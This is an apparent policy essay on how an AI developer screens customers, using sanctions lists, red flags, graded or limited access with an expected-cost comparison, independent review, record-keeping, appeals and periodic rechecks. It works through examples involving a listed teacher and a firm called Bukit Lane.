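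The developer should check the legal bars first, because favourable evidence can't remove them and because it mustn't keep serving a blocked person while its staff discuss the case. These bars can apply to a company because of who owns it, even if the company itself isn't named on a list. A developer with large data centres abroad must also consider the November 2026 rule on computing power for companies headquartered in China or Macau, which Morrison Foerster describes. The developer must refuse the teacher at this stage unless she has a licence, is covered by an exemption or has been mistaken for someone else.

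The law requires a developer to look beyond a clean search only when a red flag suggests a breach. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* proposes a wider duty. A company would count as having reason to believe that a customer was breaching the framework's standards if it knew facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask questions, and didn't ask. The newspaper report on the ministry would easily meet that test.

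Developers already grade access in some ways. Anthropic, for example, gave the public a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one it gave its cyber-defence partners. BIS also grades customers for encryption and some cybersecurity products, treating interior ministries, prisons and intelligence agencies as "more sensitive" and weather services and public libraries as "less sensitive". A developer could start from these categories but shouldn't copy them uncritically, because BIS puts local police in the less sensitive group.

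Limited access changes the arithmetic because the developer no longer has to choose between admitting and refusing. Suppose it prevents 90 percent of the harm from a misuser and costs a harmless customer a quarter as much as a refusal. If a false clearance is 20 times as costly as a false refusal, the expected costs are:

- full access: 20*p*
- limited access: 2*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)
- refusal: 1 − *p*

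Limited access does the least expected harm when the risk is between about 1.4 and 27 percent. The developer should therefore give limited access to the listed but unflagged applicant, whose risk is 23 percent, and still refuse the unlisted but flagged one, whose risk is 36 percent. If a false clearance is only twice as harmful as a false refusal, the range is about 12 to 79 percent, and limited access is best for both applicants.

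These results depend on limits that work, and limits on speed or volume hardly help if one answer is enough to do the harm. For Bukit Lane, the developer could allow ordinary document work and suspend the ministry's project, but it would need a way to tell the two apart, such as a separate account for each client. If Bukit Lane won't agree to that, the developer shouldn't count on the limit.

Independent review would be manageable if it concentrated on applicants for whom the list and the signal conflict. In the example, that is roughly 181 of the 10,000 applicants. At two hours each, reviewing them would take one person about nine weeks.

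To avoid delaying easy cases, the framework for government contracts would let a contract clearly outside its standards begin at once. Reviewers would check it within 15 business days and audit a sample every year. A large enough majority of them could take their concerns to the company's board, which would give them some power against a chief executive who ignored them. The framework includes this access to the board partly as something to give up in negotiations, but a company adopting the idea should keep it.

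The developer should write down the reasons for its decision, including which list the match came from, where the other evidence originated and what would change the decision. Noting where evidence originated makes it easier to notice when two sources rely on the same article. Lawyers may worry that this record could be used to prove what the company knew, and it could. But BIS already expects companies to have procedures for bringing what employees know to responsible senior officials, and says that failing to do so could count as self-blinding. The explanation given to the customer can be shorter. Bukit Lane needs to know that the problem is the ministry's project, but not which employee or journalist supplied the evidence.

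An appeal can do more for Bukit Lane than for the teacher. Bukit Lane might show that the newspaper named the wrong software, or that it has ended the contract. The teacher can use the developer's appeal process to prove that she is not the person listed, but only OFAC can remove her name from the list.

Finally, the developer has to recheck its decisions. OFAC offers email alerts when its lists change, and the developer should check existing customers as well as new applicants against each new version. It should also reopen a case when credible new evidence appears.

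The framework sets deadlines for correcting contracts that already exist when a company adopts it, and some are too long. The company would have 30 days to fix a problem with targeting, 90 days for untargeted profiling of people in the United States, and a year for everything else, including the ministry's profiling of its own citizens. A year is hard to justify for a hosted service that the developer can suspend the same day.

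The developer should set a review date for refused customers too. If OFAC takes the teacher off its list, the developer should write to tell her, since she may have no reason to reapply to a company that turned her away.
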